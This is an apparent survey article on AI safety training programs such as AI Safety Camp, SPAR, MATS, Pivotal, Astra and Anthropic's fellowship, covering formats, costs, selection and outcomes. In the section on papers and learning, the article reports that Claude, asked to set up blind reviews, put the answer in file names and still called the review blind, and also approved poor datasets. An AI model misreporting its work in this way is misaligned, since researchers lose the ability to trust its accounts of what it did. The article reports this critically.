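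The case for writing the code by hand is that researchers still have to recognize when a result is wrong. Someone who has once forgotten to hide the later tokens is more likely to suspect a model that does too well, whoever wrote the code. That supports keeping some of these exercises, though perhaps not four weeks of them. The rest of the time might be better spent learning to decide what to test and whether the result means anything. Some ARENA participants wanted more of this in the evaluations week, including how to choose a baseline and judge statistical significance.

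Before its eighth course, ARENA made the largest expansion of its materials so far. The additions cover new research topics, such as why training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave more widely. None of the additions that ARENA lists teaches people to work with AI coding agents, which was among the subjects participants requested most often in June 2026. ARENA said it would weigh the requests against its existing commitments.

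## Part-time research teams: AI Safety Camp and SPAR

Part-time research programs put newcomers on a real project for about three months while they keep a job or continue a degree. The two best known are AI Safety Camp and SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. Both now run online. They differ mainly in who leads the projects.

### How AI Safety Camp works

Anyone with a project idea and some research experience can apply to lead a team at AI Safety Camp. For the 2026 camp, applicants qualified if they were at least a year into a PhD, had finished a program such as MATS, or had done a research internship at an AI safety organization (AI Safety Camp, 2025). People who wanted to campaign against harmful AI development needed experience with similar work or a solid plan to recruit teammates who had it.

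Proposals were due in late September 2025. The organizers commented on each one and offered at least one call to everyone who applied on time. Applicants then had until October 19 to revise, and the organizers judged only the revised version. They ask for a plausible account of how the project would reduce the danger from AI, and on the proposal form they also ask how it might make things worse. They can accept a project without considering it a priority themselves.

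The camp published the accepted proposals on November 1, and people applied to join the ones they liked. Project leads then chose their own teams, normally three to five people including the lead. According to AI Safety Camp, the teams worked from January 12 to April 19, 2026, and met weekly. The camp planned a final online conference for late April. Members put in about ten hours a week. When the camp invited proposals, it had no money for stipends.

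Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)* lists 27 public projects for 2026. At the normal team size, these projects would involve about 80 to 135 people, compared with 159 in 2024.

Marcel Mir joined the 2024 camp after a master's degree in law and a thesis on the European Union's AI Act. In a comment on a fundraising page for AI Safety Camp, Mir says the team designed a simple way to meet the Act's requirement to disclose training data for copyright purposes. Mir worked on fitting the design to European law, and the team submitted its work to a consultation by the EU's AI Office. At the time of the comment, Mir was about to start a policy job in Brussels.

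### SPAR and MARS

SPAR started as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. SPAR (2023) reports that 12 researchers offered projects in spring 2023 and accepted 38 of 96 applicants. The student organizers thought that MATS was very selective about mentors, and that graduate students and some MATS fellows could supervise undergraduates perfectly well. Kairos later took over the program.

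SPAR now looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, which is still more than the camp requires. Tristan Williams, who led a camp project, doubts having had enough experience to lead one at SPAR and credits the camp with judging the idea as well as the person. But a SPAR mentor may spend as little as two hours a week supervising, while a camp lead must spend at least ten working on the project. Camp members therefore tend to have a leader who is less experienced but more available.

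SPAR mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week and must write regular progress reports. Projects can apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other research expenses. The three-month program ends with an online Demo Day, where teams present to AI safety organizations.

SPAR's staff screen the mentors, who then choose their own mentees. Applicants do not need research experience, though a mentor may want a particular skill. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that the most popular project in fall 2025 drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. Of people who applied to one or two projects, 13% got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Applying to more projects probably helps, although people who qualify for ten projects may also be stronger applicants.

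SPAR has grown much faster than the camp. It received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people (Kairos, 2026). In fall 2025, it had 309 mentees on 80 projects. Many of the new applications were weak, but the number of good ones also rose. Kairos, which runs SPAR, has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs, but it does not say how many of them came through SPAR.

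MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Researchers) adds an opening week in person. Its organizers at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub say it is closest to SPAR in format and applicants, and that the week together gives projects momentum. They have offered mentors $30 an hour. The fifth round had more than 20 projects and held its opening week in Oxford in July 2026, according to the Oxford Mathematical Institute. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MARS V* (2026) reports that participants then worked remotely for 8 to 10 weeks, for 8 to 15 hours a week or more. MARS paid for travel, housing and meals during the opening week and gave each team a research manager.

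### Arb Research's assessment of the camp

The most careful attempt to measure what such a program achieves is a study of AI Safety Camp. The camp's organizers say in their *Funding case* that they commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to survey and interview alumni. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb published the first results in 2024.

Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp, and the camp lists Arb among the organizations that grew out of conversations there. The assessment presents Leech as a typical researcher produced by the camp. Holton, who had no connection with the camp, did the main work, but the directors and the camp's organizers could comment before publication. Arb disclosed these ties, and Remmelt Ellen, one of the organizers, said they were reason enough to treat the assessment with some skepticism.

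Holton looked up the later publications of 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth or sixth camp. All three camps were online, and enough time had passed for new work to appear. He found 21 people (20.8%) who had published nothing before the camp and at least one piece on AI or AI safety afterward, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Eight of them (7.9% of the 101) had no previous research experience in AI or a related field and had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

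Arb also surveyed alumni and received 24 replies. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for no one who did not reply, it was pivotal for 1.6% of 249 people. Arb considered 7.9% the most reasonable figure and estimated, with 70% confidence, that a camp run the same way would turn 5% to 10% of participants into new researchers.

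"Researcher" here can mean someone with a single publication, possibly about AI in general. But the method misses people like Mir, who may do useful policy work without publishing research. Arb warned that it was optimistic to assume the 21 would not have published without the camp. The same doubt applies to the eight, and Arb did not track rejected applicants for comparison.

Holton had expected nearly everyone to be on a path into AI safety already, but found several clear exceptions. Those cases are good evidence that the camp sometimes changes a career, but there are too few to show how often.

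### From 5–10% to a cost per researcher

Arb divided the cost of a camp by the number of new researchers it produced:

cost per new researcher = budget ÷ (participants × share who become researchers because of the camp)

Arb assumed 100 participants and a budget of either $60,000 or $300,000. The lower budget is close to the organizers' figure of $58,000 for a basic camp, which covers four months' pay for two organizers but no stipends. Arb's headline range runs from $12,000 per researcher, for a $60,000 camp that produces five, to $30,000 per researcher, for a $300,000 camp that produces ten.

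But that range pairs the low budget with the low success rate and the high budget with the high one. The opposite pairings give $6,000 and $60,000, which Arb reported as its optimistic and pessimistic estimates. The table below repeats the calculation for the other rates Arb found.

| Share who become researchers | Where the share comes from | Cost each, $60,000 camp | Cost each, $300,000 camp |
|---|---|---|---|
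| 1.6% | Survey, assuming no effect on people who did not reply | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| 5% | Low end of Arb's estimate | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 7.9% | Tracked participants without earlier research experience | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 10% | High end of Arb's estimate | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 20.8% | All tracked participants who first published after the camp | $2,900 | $14,000 |

Within Arb's own estimate, the budget matters most, because it varies fivefold while the success rate varies twofold. But a funder can look up the budget, so the main uncertainty is the success rate, which varies thirteenfold across Arb's evidence. With only eight successes among 101 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15% because of chance alone. If half of those eight would have entered the field anyway, the cost doubles to about $15,000 or $75,000.

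The calculation also leaves out the participants' time. At ten hours a week for 14 weeks, 100 people do 14,000 hours of mostly unpaid work.

Arb compared its result with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports people and projects in AI safety. The fund's skill-building grants averaged $53,000 a year. The camp looks cheap by comparison, but many of its alumni need more training before anyone will employ them, and some go on to MATS, which bears much of the cost. Arb acknowledged that programs at different stages complement each other, and that new researchers add little if the field is short of money to pay them. It tentatively concluded that creating a researcher through the camp was slightly more valuable than funding a typical project.

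### The 2024 funding crisis

In early 2024, the organizers announced that they were running the ninth camp without funding and would not run a tenth unless they raised some. They cited Arb's preliminary estimate in their appeal. One critic on the forum LessWrong estimated a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason to refuse.

The critic pointed out that all but two of the camp's listed papers were from 2021 or earlier, and that neither of the newer ones had appeared at a top conference. MATS had become more prestigious and would probably attract the best applicants. The critic also questioned Ellen's judgment. Ellen believes that nobody can make AGI safe, and had shared arguments for this view that some researchers dismissed as crankery.

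Defenders replied that the list contained only eight papers from all the camps since 2018, so the rate had hardly fallen. They added that the camp had never aimed at prestigious publications and that the list omitted what alumni wrote later. Linda Linsefors, the other organizer, said that MATS could not serve everyone worth training and that the camp deliberately took people MATS would miss. She and Ellen chose projects separately, and she chose most of them. A donor who worked at Apollo Research, a safety organization, thought that four of the six people on its interpretability team had attended a camp.

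Someone who had evaluated the 2023 camp for the Long-Term Future Fund raised a more serious objection. The evaluator thought the project leads were much weaker than in earlier years, was excited about only a small fraction of the teams, and recommended against funding the camp. Praise from earlier alumni does not address this objection. Neither does Arb's report, which tracked camps held before AI Safety Camp relied on an open call for leads. The donor from Apollo looked briefly at the newer projects and thought they were no worse on average than the 2022 projects, which established mentors had proposed, but nobody in the dispute had systematic evidence on the newer camps.

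The appeal raised just enough to pay both organizers for one more camp, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024). That camp, in 2025, received 405 applications for 32 projects, 65% more than the year before. Linsefors has since returned to research. Ellen still runs the projects on stopping or pausing AI, which AI Safety Camp says have doubled to ten. Robert Kralisch runs the technical projects.

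AI Safety Camp sought $126,000 to cover the basic costs of its twelfth camp, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund matching donations until the end of March 2026. The camp also promised to examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously. Chris Leong, a former project lead and a supporter of the camp, had asked for stricter filtering because newcomers are poorly placed to judge which projects make sense. Linsefors had replied that the camp already required every project to have a sensible case for its impact.

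### Access, supervision and dropouts

These programs run online, which keeps them cheap and opens them to people who cannot move to London or Berkeley. Participants don't need a visa or have to quit their jobs. Erik Leklem, for example, joined a 2026 camp project while planning to leave a US government career in national security for AI safety.

*Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, a 2022 post based on interviews with participants and mentors, suggests that people mainly learned whether research suited them and came away with work to show employers. Some decided against alignment research, which is useful to learn from three months of evenings and weekends. Most thought they would prefer working remotely to meeting in person, though they had not tried both. Participants got surprisingly little from their mentors, most of whom had time for little more than occasional comments and proofreading the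 final report.

The camp's current rule that leads must work on their own projects partly solves this problem. SPAR has had more trouble with it. Its first organizers admitted they had been less able to notice when projects were going off track. Kairos now plans to hire research managers to support newer or less experienced mentors.

Neither program appears to publish the share of participants who finish, though one would expect many dropouts because unpaid part-time work is easy to abandon. Before its final talks in 2024, AI Safety Camp mentioned that "a few projects got cancelled". It scheduled between 25 and 30 talks for the 26 projects that had begun, so most teams probably presented something, but some of their members may have left by then. *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) advertised more than 90 projects, but Kairos counted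 only 80 for that round, so a completion rate can't be calculated from those numbers either. Nearly everyone finished TARA, but that course met in person and took deposits.

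## Full-time mentored research fellowships: MATS and its counterparts

Full-time research fellowships pay people to work under a mentor for two to five months, so fellows, unlike members of part-time teams, do not have to fit research around a job or a degree.

MATS, the largest of these programs, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors in its first full-scale cohort (MATS, *Summer 2022*) and announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026 (MATS, *Summer 2026*). Many mentors work in groups that share projects, so the near-equal numbers do not mean that each fellow has a separate mentor.

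Applicants choose one or more tracks, which are broad research areas, and then apply to streams within them. A stream is a mentor or group of mentors with their own projects. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists seven tracks: empirical research (experiments on AI models), theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. Most of the work is experimental. Ryan Kidd, the co-director, told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that evaluations, interpretability, and oversight and control together made up about 70% of the program, and governance about 10%.

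### From arrival to the extension

A fellow who attended MATS from January to March 2026 described the experience in *The serious people are in War Mode*. The fellow had no PhD or formal research experience and had never used a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI experiments. The fellow's mentors were Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, who lead the Team Shard stream.

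The fellow and a teammate spent about five of the twelve weeks exploring ideas and running small experiments to see which were worth pursuing. Most teams, as far as the fellow could tell, took no more than two weeks. MATS says that in the stream led by Anthropic researchers, dozens of researchers pitch ideas at the start, and fellows try some of them for about a week before submitting their preferences. Each fellow starts on a project in the second week, and whoever pitched it becomes the main mentor.

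MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues surveyed the winter 2023–24 cohort and found that the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. One Team Shard fellow, who worked in a pair, wrote that their whole week led up to Thursday morning, when the two had just under an hour to present their experiments and plan the next ones. The fellow was discouraged to learn that a day's work could never have worked, but found the precise feedback extremely valuable. Because mentors have full-time jobs and are often unavailable between meetings, the fellow advises newcomers to answer quickly when a mentor sends a message.

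Each fellow also has a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning and with problems the mentor has no time for. MATS used to offer optional coaching instead, on topics such as time management. In autumn 2023 it tried compulsory weekly check-ins with fellows mentored by Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher. A staff member asked each fellow about the project's progress, obstacles and computing needs, and about any feedback for Perez, then sent him a summary. Perez said the summaries provided almost all the value of one-to-one check-ins.

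MATS extended the arrangement to the next cohort. Rocket and colleagues report that the median fellow thought research management had gained them 10 productive hours and was worth $1,000, while the median mentor put the figures at 4 hours and $3,000. These are guesses, but they suggest that mentors value their time much more highly than fellows do, and mentors' time is what MATS most needs to save.

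Kidd says that fellows must justify what they spend on computing, but that most spend far less than their budget and almost nobody runs short. The pair on Team Shard, however, needed more than their allowance of $1,000 per fellow per week and asked for another $3,000. A few fellows who trained models with reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 in three months. One fellow had assumed before MATS that an ordinary salary could pay for such experiments, but afterward thought this was largely impossible. For summer 2026, MATS offered a computing budget of $24,000, which works out to twice the earlier weekly rate.

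MATS tries to leave fellows with little to do except research. It provides housing and pays for meals, and staff handle requests for things like snacks or a new monitor. One fellow estimates that most people worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and a few more on weekends. Outside researchers give seminars, but the median fellow in winter 2023–24 considered these a small part of the program's value. 38% of that cohort found mentorship the most valuable part.

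MATS fellows have two assignments, a research plan and a presentation. The plan, traditionally due about halfway through the program, explains which danger from AI the project addresses, how the work could reduce it and what the fellow will do next. At the end, fellows present their results to one another and to local researchers at a symposium. In winter 2023–24 they gave ten-minute talks over two days, and MATS planned poster presentations for summer 2026.

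Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, with funding and mentorship. MATS bases its decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the two assignments, and about 75% of fellows continue. According to the *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* listing, those who continue receive $7,680 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. They see less of their mentors and have more freedom to run their own projects.

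The extension accounts for most of the time fellows spend at MATS. If 75% of a cohort stay for six months after the 12-week program, the extension is about 62% of the cohort's total time, close to MATS's own estimate of 60%. If the same 75% stayed for a year, it would be about 76%. MATS is therefore mainly a program of fairly independent research, with a short, closely supervised stage at the beginning.

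The fellow from Team Shard advises others to wait until the extension to apply for jobs, because a strong reference from a mentor will help more than an early start. Waiting carries some risk. Five months after the 2024 extension, three of the 18 people MATS followed up with had no paid position. MATS attributed this partly to shortcomings in its own support for people leaving the program, some of whom had no backup plan.

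### How MATS chooses mentors

MATS staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so they rely on people who are. MATS describes a "chain of trust" in which staff choose advisors, advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. Staff oversee each step.

For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors. They asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS planned to take 80. To help choose mentors, staff listed about 100 possible advisors, invited 30 and recruited 12, from research nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, think tanks and grantmakers. The advisors rated mentor applicants out of 10, mostly in fields they knew, and recommended how many fellows each should have. The median applicant received four ratings.

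MATS generally accepted people with an average of 7 or more, and took some with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. It made an exception for a late applicant who was very prominent in the field. MATS ended up with 38 mentors and 77 fellows. It tried to fill the last three places from its waiting list of mentors, but even with 87 volunteers it could not find quite enough supervision it was happy with.

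Advisors could use such a system to favor their own kind of research. MATS has named 10 of the 12 advisors (the other two asked not to be named), and several of them, including Perez and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, have been MATS mentors. MATS ignores advisors' ratings of themselves, but they can still rate colleagues and rivals.

However, the outcome does not suggest simple favoritism. Six advisors worked on interpretability and six on AI control and related testing, yet MATS accepted only 7 of 24 applicants in interpretability, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control. More than half of the final talks the previous winter had featured interpretability, and MATS had decided to reduce its share.

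Outsiders cannot check the advisors' individual judgments. A commenter on MATS's description of its selection process argued that statistics about the advisors' fields and employers were not enough to audit it. MATS replied that advisors give more honest ratings in private, as in anonymous peer review. It later published the ten advisors' names, but not their reasons for accepting or rejecting anyone.

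According to Kidd, MATS now consults 20 to 40 advisors about mentors. They have tended to rate governance researchers relatively low, even though many of the advisors work on governance themselves. Kidd suspects that good governance research is harder to do, because it is harder to see what anyone could act on. Alternatively, advisors may find its quality harder to judge. Either way, a system that relies on expert ratings will favor fields where experts agree about what good work looks like, unless staff correct for this.

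Mentors strongly influence the rest of the program. Kidd calls the selection of fellows "something like a service to mentors". According to *MATS fellow selection*, each stream reviewed its own applicants until summer 2026, when MATS introduced a central review. MATS has good reason to accommodate mentors, 95% of whom said in winter 2023–24 that taking another fellow would take time away from their own projects. But a mentor who needs experiments done this summer may prefer a fast programmer to someone who would become a better researcher over several years. Since more people want to mentor than MATS can support (115 applied for summer 2025), it can ask mentors to give more weight to applicants' long-term potential.

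### European fellowships, PIBBSS and Astra

Several European fellowships grew out of summer programs on existential risk, which covered threats to humanity's survival such as AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford ran summer research fellowships of this kind before it closed in 2024. Groups in Cambridge and Switzerland started their own, which became the ERA and Pivotal fellowships. Both now focus mainly on AI.

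ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 people, each with a separate project. Seven work on technical safety, eight on technical governance and nine on AI governance, so the balance is almost the reverse of MATS's. One technical fellow is looking inside a model for signs that it has recognized a test, even when its output doesn't mention one. A former corporate lawyer is studying criminal liability for companies that develop AI dangerously. The fellows range from undergraduates to a specialist who spent nearly a decade at the United Nations Development Programme. One has a PhD in alignment and had already completed MATS and another fellowship, LASR Labs, so MATS isn't always the last program a fellow attends.

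Pivotal moved to London, where it hosts about 25 fellows at a time in the LISA office. Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026), in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, report 129 alumni from seven cohorts, including first-year undergraduates and experienced professionals without degrees. In their experience, a good match with a particular mentor can matter more than an applicant's background.

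LASR Labs, also in London, puts fellows into small teams that each write a paper with a supervisor. The Center on Long-Term Risk's fellowship has a narrower purpose than the other London programs. Its fellows study how to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, which advanced AI might cause even if humanity survived.

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, began as a way to bring researchers into AI safety from other fields that study intelligent behavior, such as biology and the social sciences. Kidd describes its projects on interpretability and agency as "moonshotty", meaning unlikely to work but potentially very important if they did. He thinks most people who pursue entirely new ideas in AI safety should already be experts in something else, and PIBBSS has recruited on that basis.

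Astra is more closely connected to employers. Its fellows work at Constellation in Berkeley with mentors from organizations such as Redwood Research, and Constellation expects many of them to join the participating organizations. The *Astra Fellowship* page gives two examples from earlier cohorts. Michael Chen worked with METR, which tests what AI models can do, and joined its policy team immediately afterward. Aryan Bhatt had a mentor from Redwood Research and now leads a team there.

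The table compares three programs with similar support but different lengths. The details of Astra's current round come from Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.

| | MATS, autumn 2026 | Pivotal, summer 2026 | Astra, September 2026 to February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 9 weeks | About 5 months |
| Place | Berkeley or London | London | Berkeley, with a second base in London |
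| Stipend | $5,000 a month | £6,000 in total, or £8,000 for senior fellows | $8,400 a month |
| Who sets the project | Depends on the mentor | Fellow and mentor, with a research manager's help | Fellow and mentor, after the host organization pitches projects |
| Solo or team | Usually solo, with teams in some streams | Fellow meets a mentor one to one | Fellow works with a mentor at a host organization |
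| Expected output | Research plan and presentation, often a paper later | Usually a paper or policy brief | Research or engineering work, then a job or a new organization |
| Extension | 6 to 12 months | Up to 6 months | 3 months in the January 2026 round |

### Who chooses the project

At MATS in winter 2023–24, mentors most often shaped a fellow's project without dictating it, though some assigned a topic or offered a list. Mentors' control still varies widely. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks set the direction and let fellows decide how to carry it out. A biosecurity mentor in the autumn 2026 cohort gives fellows "wide latitude" to choose, but offers only strategic advice and will not debug code.

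A project proposed by the mentor can start sooner, and the mentor probably has more reason to help with it. The fellow from Team Shard thought many mentors take part to get research done that they have no time to do themselves. Mentors are also more likely than fellows to know what other groups have tried. Some fellows who had a lot of freedom in winter 2023–24 found it difficult. One reported that the direction was "left quite open ended" and that they were mostly on their own. Another valued the freedom but would have liked the mentor to be more involved. These two were among the less satisfied (fellows rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average), but their experience shows that fellows given a lot of independence can end up with too little support.

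The argument for letting fellows choose their own projects is that they will have to do so later. MATS expects a high degree of autonomy in the extension, and someone who has spent ten weeks on an assigned problem has had little practice choosing one. Kidd worries that fellows who know only their own project will not know how to pick a good research direction afterward. Team Shard encourages fellows to pursue their own ideas, but it took them five weeks to settle on one, which left seven to work on it. Spending that long on the choice is reasonable if most fellows can expect an extension, but it would be a poor plan for a program that ended after nine weeks.

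Some streams compromise by letting fellows choose among projects that mentors propose. MATS's *Google DeepMind* describes one such stream, in which mentors present their projects shortly before the program starts. Fellows read about the projects, question the mentors and talk to one another, then rank their favorites, and the mentors try to satisfy as many preferences as they can. This seems the best default for a first project, because fellows get some practice at judging research questions without spending weeks on ideas that an experienced researcher would have rejected.

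### Working alone or in a team

MATS says its fellows usually work on independent projects, though those in the Google DeepMind stream work in teams of two or three. LASR Labs organizes its program around teams.

Teams make better use of a mentor's time. The median fellow in the winter 2024–25 cohort shared a mentor with two others. If a mentor has three hours a week for three fellows, separate projects get an hour each, while a joint project gets all three hours. Teammates can also check each other's code and keep going when one of them is stuck.

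Fellows who work on separate projects but share an office still get some of the help a team would provide. One winter 2023–24 fellow, whose mentor knew the project only in outline, got enough guidance from another fellow and the research manager. A remote program would have a stronger reason to use teams.

The main drawback of team projects for fellows is that they must share the credit. An employer who reads a paper by four people may not know which of them had the idea or made the experiment work. Projects in the Anthropic stream usually lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author, which helps, but joint first authorship means little when all four members of a team share it. Teams also have practical problems. Fellows in the 2024 extension asked for better guidance on managing software that several people used at once, and MATS has long had staff who help resolve conflicts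 between fellows.

There is still only anecdotal evidence on whether team or solo projects train better researchers. Team projects seem better for people who need practice running experiments, and solo projects for people who need to show they can lead a project.

### Nine weeks or five months

MATS's best evidence on program length comes from the 36 fellows in its 2024 extension. Almost all said they had only begun to build momentum during the ten-week program and were far from publishable results. They used the extension to finish their experiments and write their papers. About three-quarters eventually published something, counting blog posts and code. Even with the four extra months, about a third of the fellows fell short of their own goals, about a third met them and about a third exceeded them.

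These fellows had all chosen to stay, so they were more likely than others to think they needed more time. But the programs have acted on the same conclusion. MATS has kept its main program at 10 to 12 weeks but lengthened the extension from four months to between six and twelve months. Häberli and colleagues say extensions have become a substantial part of what Pivotal offers. Many MATS and Pivotal fellows therefore spend longer on their research than the five months of an Astra fellowship.

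The programs differ in when each side has to commit. A nine-week program fits into a summer vacation or a leave from work, and a fellow who dislikes research can stop without having lost much. Astra's current round runs from September to February, which is difficult for most students, but its fellows know from the start that they will have five months and can choose a more ambitious project.

A short program also lets the organizers drop projects that are going badly, but they rarely do. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied for an extension, and Pivotal about 90%. If nearly everyone who wants to continue can, programs could decide on extensions earlier, for example halfway through, when MATS fellows submit their research plans. Fellows could then plan the second half of their projects knowing whether they will be extended.

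### In person or remote

MATS, Pivotal and Astra all want fellows in the office, and the fellow from Team Shard gives a good reason. At dinner and in casual conversation, other fellows mentioned unpublished work, which kept the pair from pursuing two good ideas that other researchers were already working on. The fellow came from a country with very few AI safety researchers and had not realized how much of the field's knowledge was unavailable online.

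Fellows can get some of this information by message. MATS has a Slack workspace where a fellow could usually find an author of any recent safety paper. A remote fellow could use it too, but would have to know what to ask, whereas conversation at dinner is most useful for problems that a fellow does not know about.

Whether the mentor is in the same building matters less. In *Team Shard*, Turner and Cloud contrast their own practice with "a half-hour call with a remote mentor once a week". Each of them meets every fellow for about 45 minutes a week, and the team also meets in person. They were advertising their stream, but one fellow in winter 2023–24 did have the experience they warn about, with short weekly calls near the end and almost no help in between. Another fellow talked through ideas with a mentor over video and considered it "a huge value add". The first fellow's problem seems to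 have been a lack of time and attention from the mentor, which can also happen when both work in the same building.

Almost half of the fellows in the 2024 MATS extension worked remotely, mainly because of visas or for personal reasons. None of the extension fellows dropped out, although some asked for more help connecting remote fellows with others. In the main program, mentors largely decide whether fellows can participate remotely. MATS usually offers its London office to people who cannot get an American visa, but it does not sponsor British visas, so this only helps people who can enter the country without its sponsorship.

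Ten-hour days away from home also exclude many parents and carers. MATS makes some allowance for such obligations and can reduce the commitment to 20 hours a week for exceptionally strong candidates. The most practical compromise may be for fellows to spend the first few months in an office, where they meet the people whose advice they will need, and then continue from home, as many already do.

### Papers and learning

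A paper gives fellows something to show employers. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, more than 60% of MATS fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. Kidd warns that MATS looks good on a résumé but is often not enough without a strong piece of work. Aiming for a paper also gives fellows a deadline and makes them explain their results to people outside the project.

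MATS also aims to give fellows depth in one specialty, breadth across the field, and "taste", the ability to judge what to investigate and when to give up. Fellows in winter 2023–24 thought they had improved by 1.5 points on a 10-point scale in depth, 1.9 in breadth and 1.4 in taste. These self-assessments have the same weaknesses as ARENA's.

When learning and research compete for time, fellows tend to choose research. MATS held seven weekly discussions that winter on questions such as how hard alignment is and which research deserves priority. The median fellow attended four, and more than half of the cohort wanted fewer. MATS had enrolled everyone who did not opt out, but decided that future fellows would have to opt in. Kidd says mentors do not select much for broad knowledge, and considers this something of a weakness if the program does not teach it.

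The fellow from Team Shard noticed that many people at MATS, especially the Anthropic mentors, were in a "war mode" in which they worked extremely hard and lost interest in most other things. A commenter replied that staying in this state too long could make it hard to ask whether the work was worth doing, a question that is particularly important for safety staff at a company developing advanced AI. Fellows in Turner and Cloud's stream have some protection against this because they spend so long deciding what to do, but the pressure to move faster was constant there too.

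Working fast also makes it easier to accept bad results, particularly when an AI model has done part of the work. The fellow repeatedly asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to set up blind reviews, in which other copies of the model would examine a dataset and guess what behavior it contained. Claude often put the answer in the file name and then reported that the review was blind. It also approved datasets that turned out to be poor when the fellow read them. Learning to catch such mistakes is an important part of learning to do research, even if the project never becomes a paper.

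A paper is the wrong goal for some projects. Pivotal's fellows often write policy briefs, which officials are more likely to read. At Astra, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean started work with Daniel Kokotajlo on a scenario of how AI might develop. It became *AI 2027*, and they later co-founded the AI Futures Project. If the program had required a conference paper, they might well have written something that far fewer people would have read.

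## Fellowships run by AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI run fellowships in which the company pays the fellows, provides the mentors and strongly influences what they study. Anthropic's is older, and it is the only one with results to examine.

### How the Anthropic Fellows Program works

Anthropic designed the pilot of its Fellows Program mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety. Starting in March 2025, the pilot offered 10 to 15 fellows $2,100 a week each for six months, plus about $10,000 per fellow per month for computing and other research costs. A later round, for about 32 fellows, was due to start that October, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Fellows Program 2025* (2025).

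By 2026 the fellowship lasted four months and paid a stipend of $3,850 a week. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, puts the total at a little more than $65,000, compared with about $55,000 for the six-month pilot. The stipend is almost $17,000 a month, about twice what Astra pays and more than three times what MATS pays, although MATS also provides housing and meals. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing.

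Anthropic researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor. Fellows are not employees. They work from shared offices in Berkeley or London, or remotely within the United States, Britain or Canada. In the pilot, they could use only open-source models and public APIs, which let any customer run a company's models. Anthropic now says fellows "primarily" use these.

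Fellows can still do a lot with public models. One group developed a way to trace some of the steps a language model takes toward an answer, and released the software. Other researchers can use it on certain open models and change values inside the model to test their explanations of what it is doing. Another group built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain.

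Applicants must be fluent in Python and already have the right to work in one of the three countries, because Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows. Constellation manages the applications, which involve a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites a May 2026 estimate that about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants get in. That would be about 32 people, the planned size of the October 2025 cohort, so the estimate may describe only that round, not the larger 2026 program.

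### From safety research to five workstreams

The pilot of Anthropic's fellowship covered only AI safety. By June 2026, the program had five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. One possible reinforcement learning project is to build training environments that make Claude more capable in the fellow's area of expertise. This is capabilities work, whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. Anthropic refers to some fellows' projects as "capabilities-focused". Constellation supports the fellows working on safety and security, while Anthropic supports the capabilities fellows directly.

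Anthropic's criteria for fellows have also changed. At launch, it looked for people excited about doing safety research full time, including after the fellowship. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it also wanted them to be interested in working at Anthropic full time. By June, the general criteria included excitement about "empirical AI research", without the word "safety". Anthropic still wants all fellows to care about making AI safe and beneficial, and for the safety workstream it still favors people who want to reduce catastrophic risks.

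In June, applicants to all five workstreams used the same form. Anthropic asked for their preferences but considered them for every workstream by default. It said it was working on separate applications for safety and capabilities projects. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a careers notice from September, still lists all five workstreams for the January 2027 cohort. Applicants who want to work only on safety should therefore say so, and employers can no longer assume that a former Anthropic fellow has done safety research.

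### Publication and hiring figures

Anthropic announced its first results on December 11, 2025, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025). Anthropic has since published three more sets of figures.

| Date | Source | Research output | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Anthropic's announcement | Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers | Over 40% of the first cohort joined full-time |
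| By January 2026 | Anthropic's job posting | Over 80% in "previous cohorts" produced papers | Over 40% in previous cohorts received a full-time offer |
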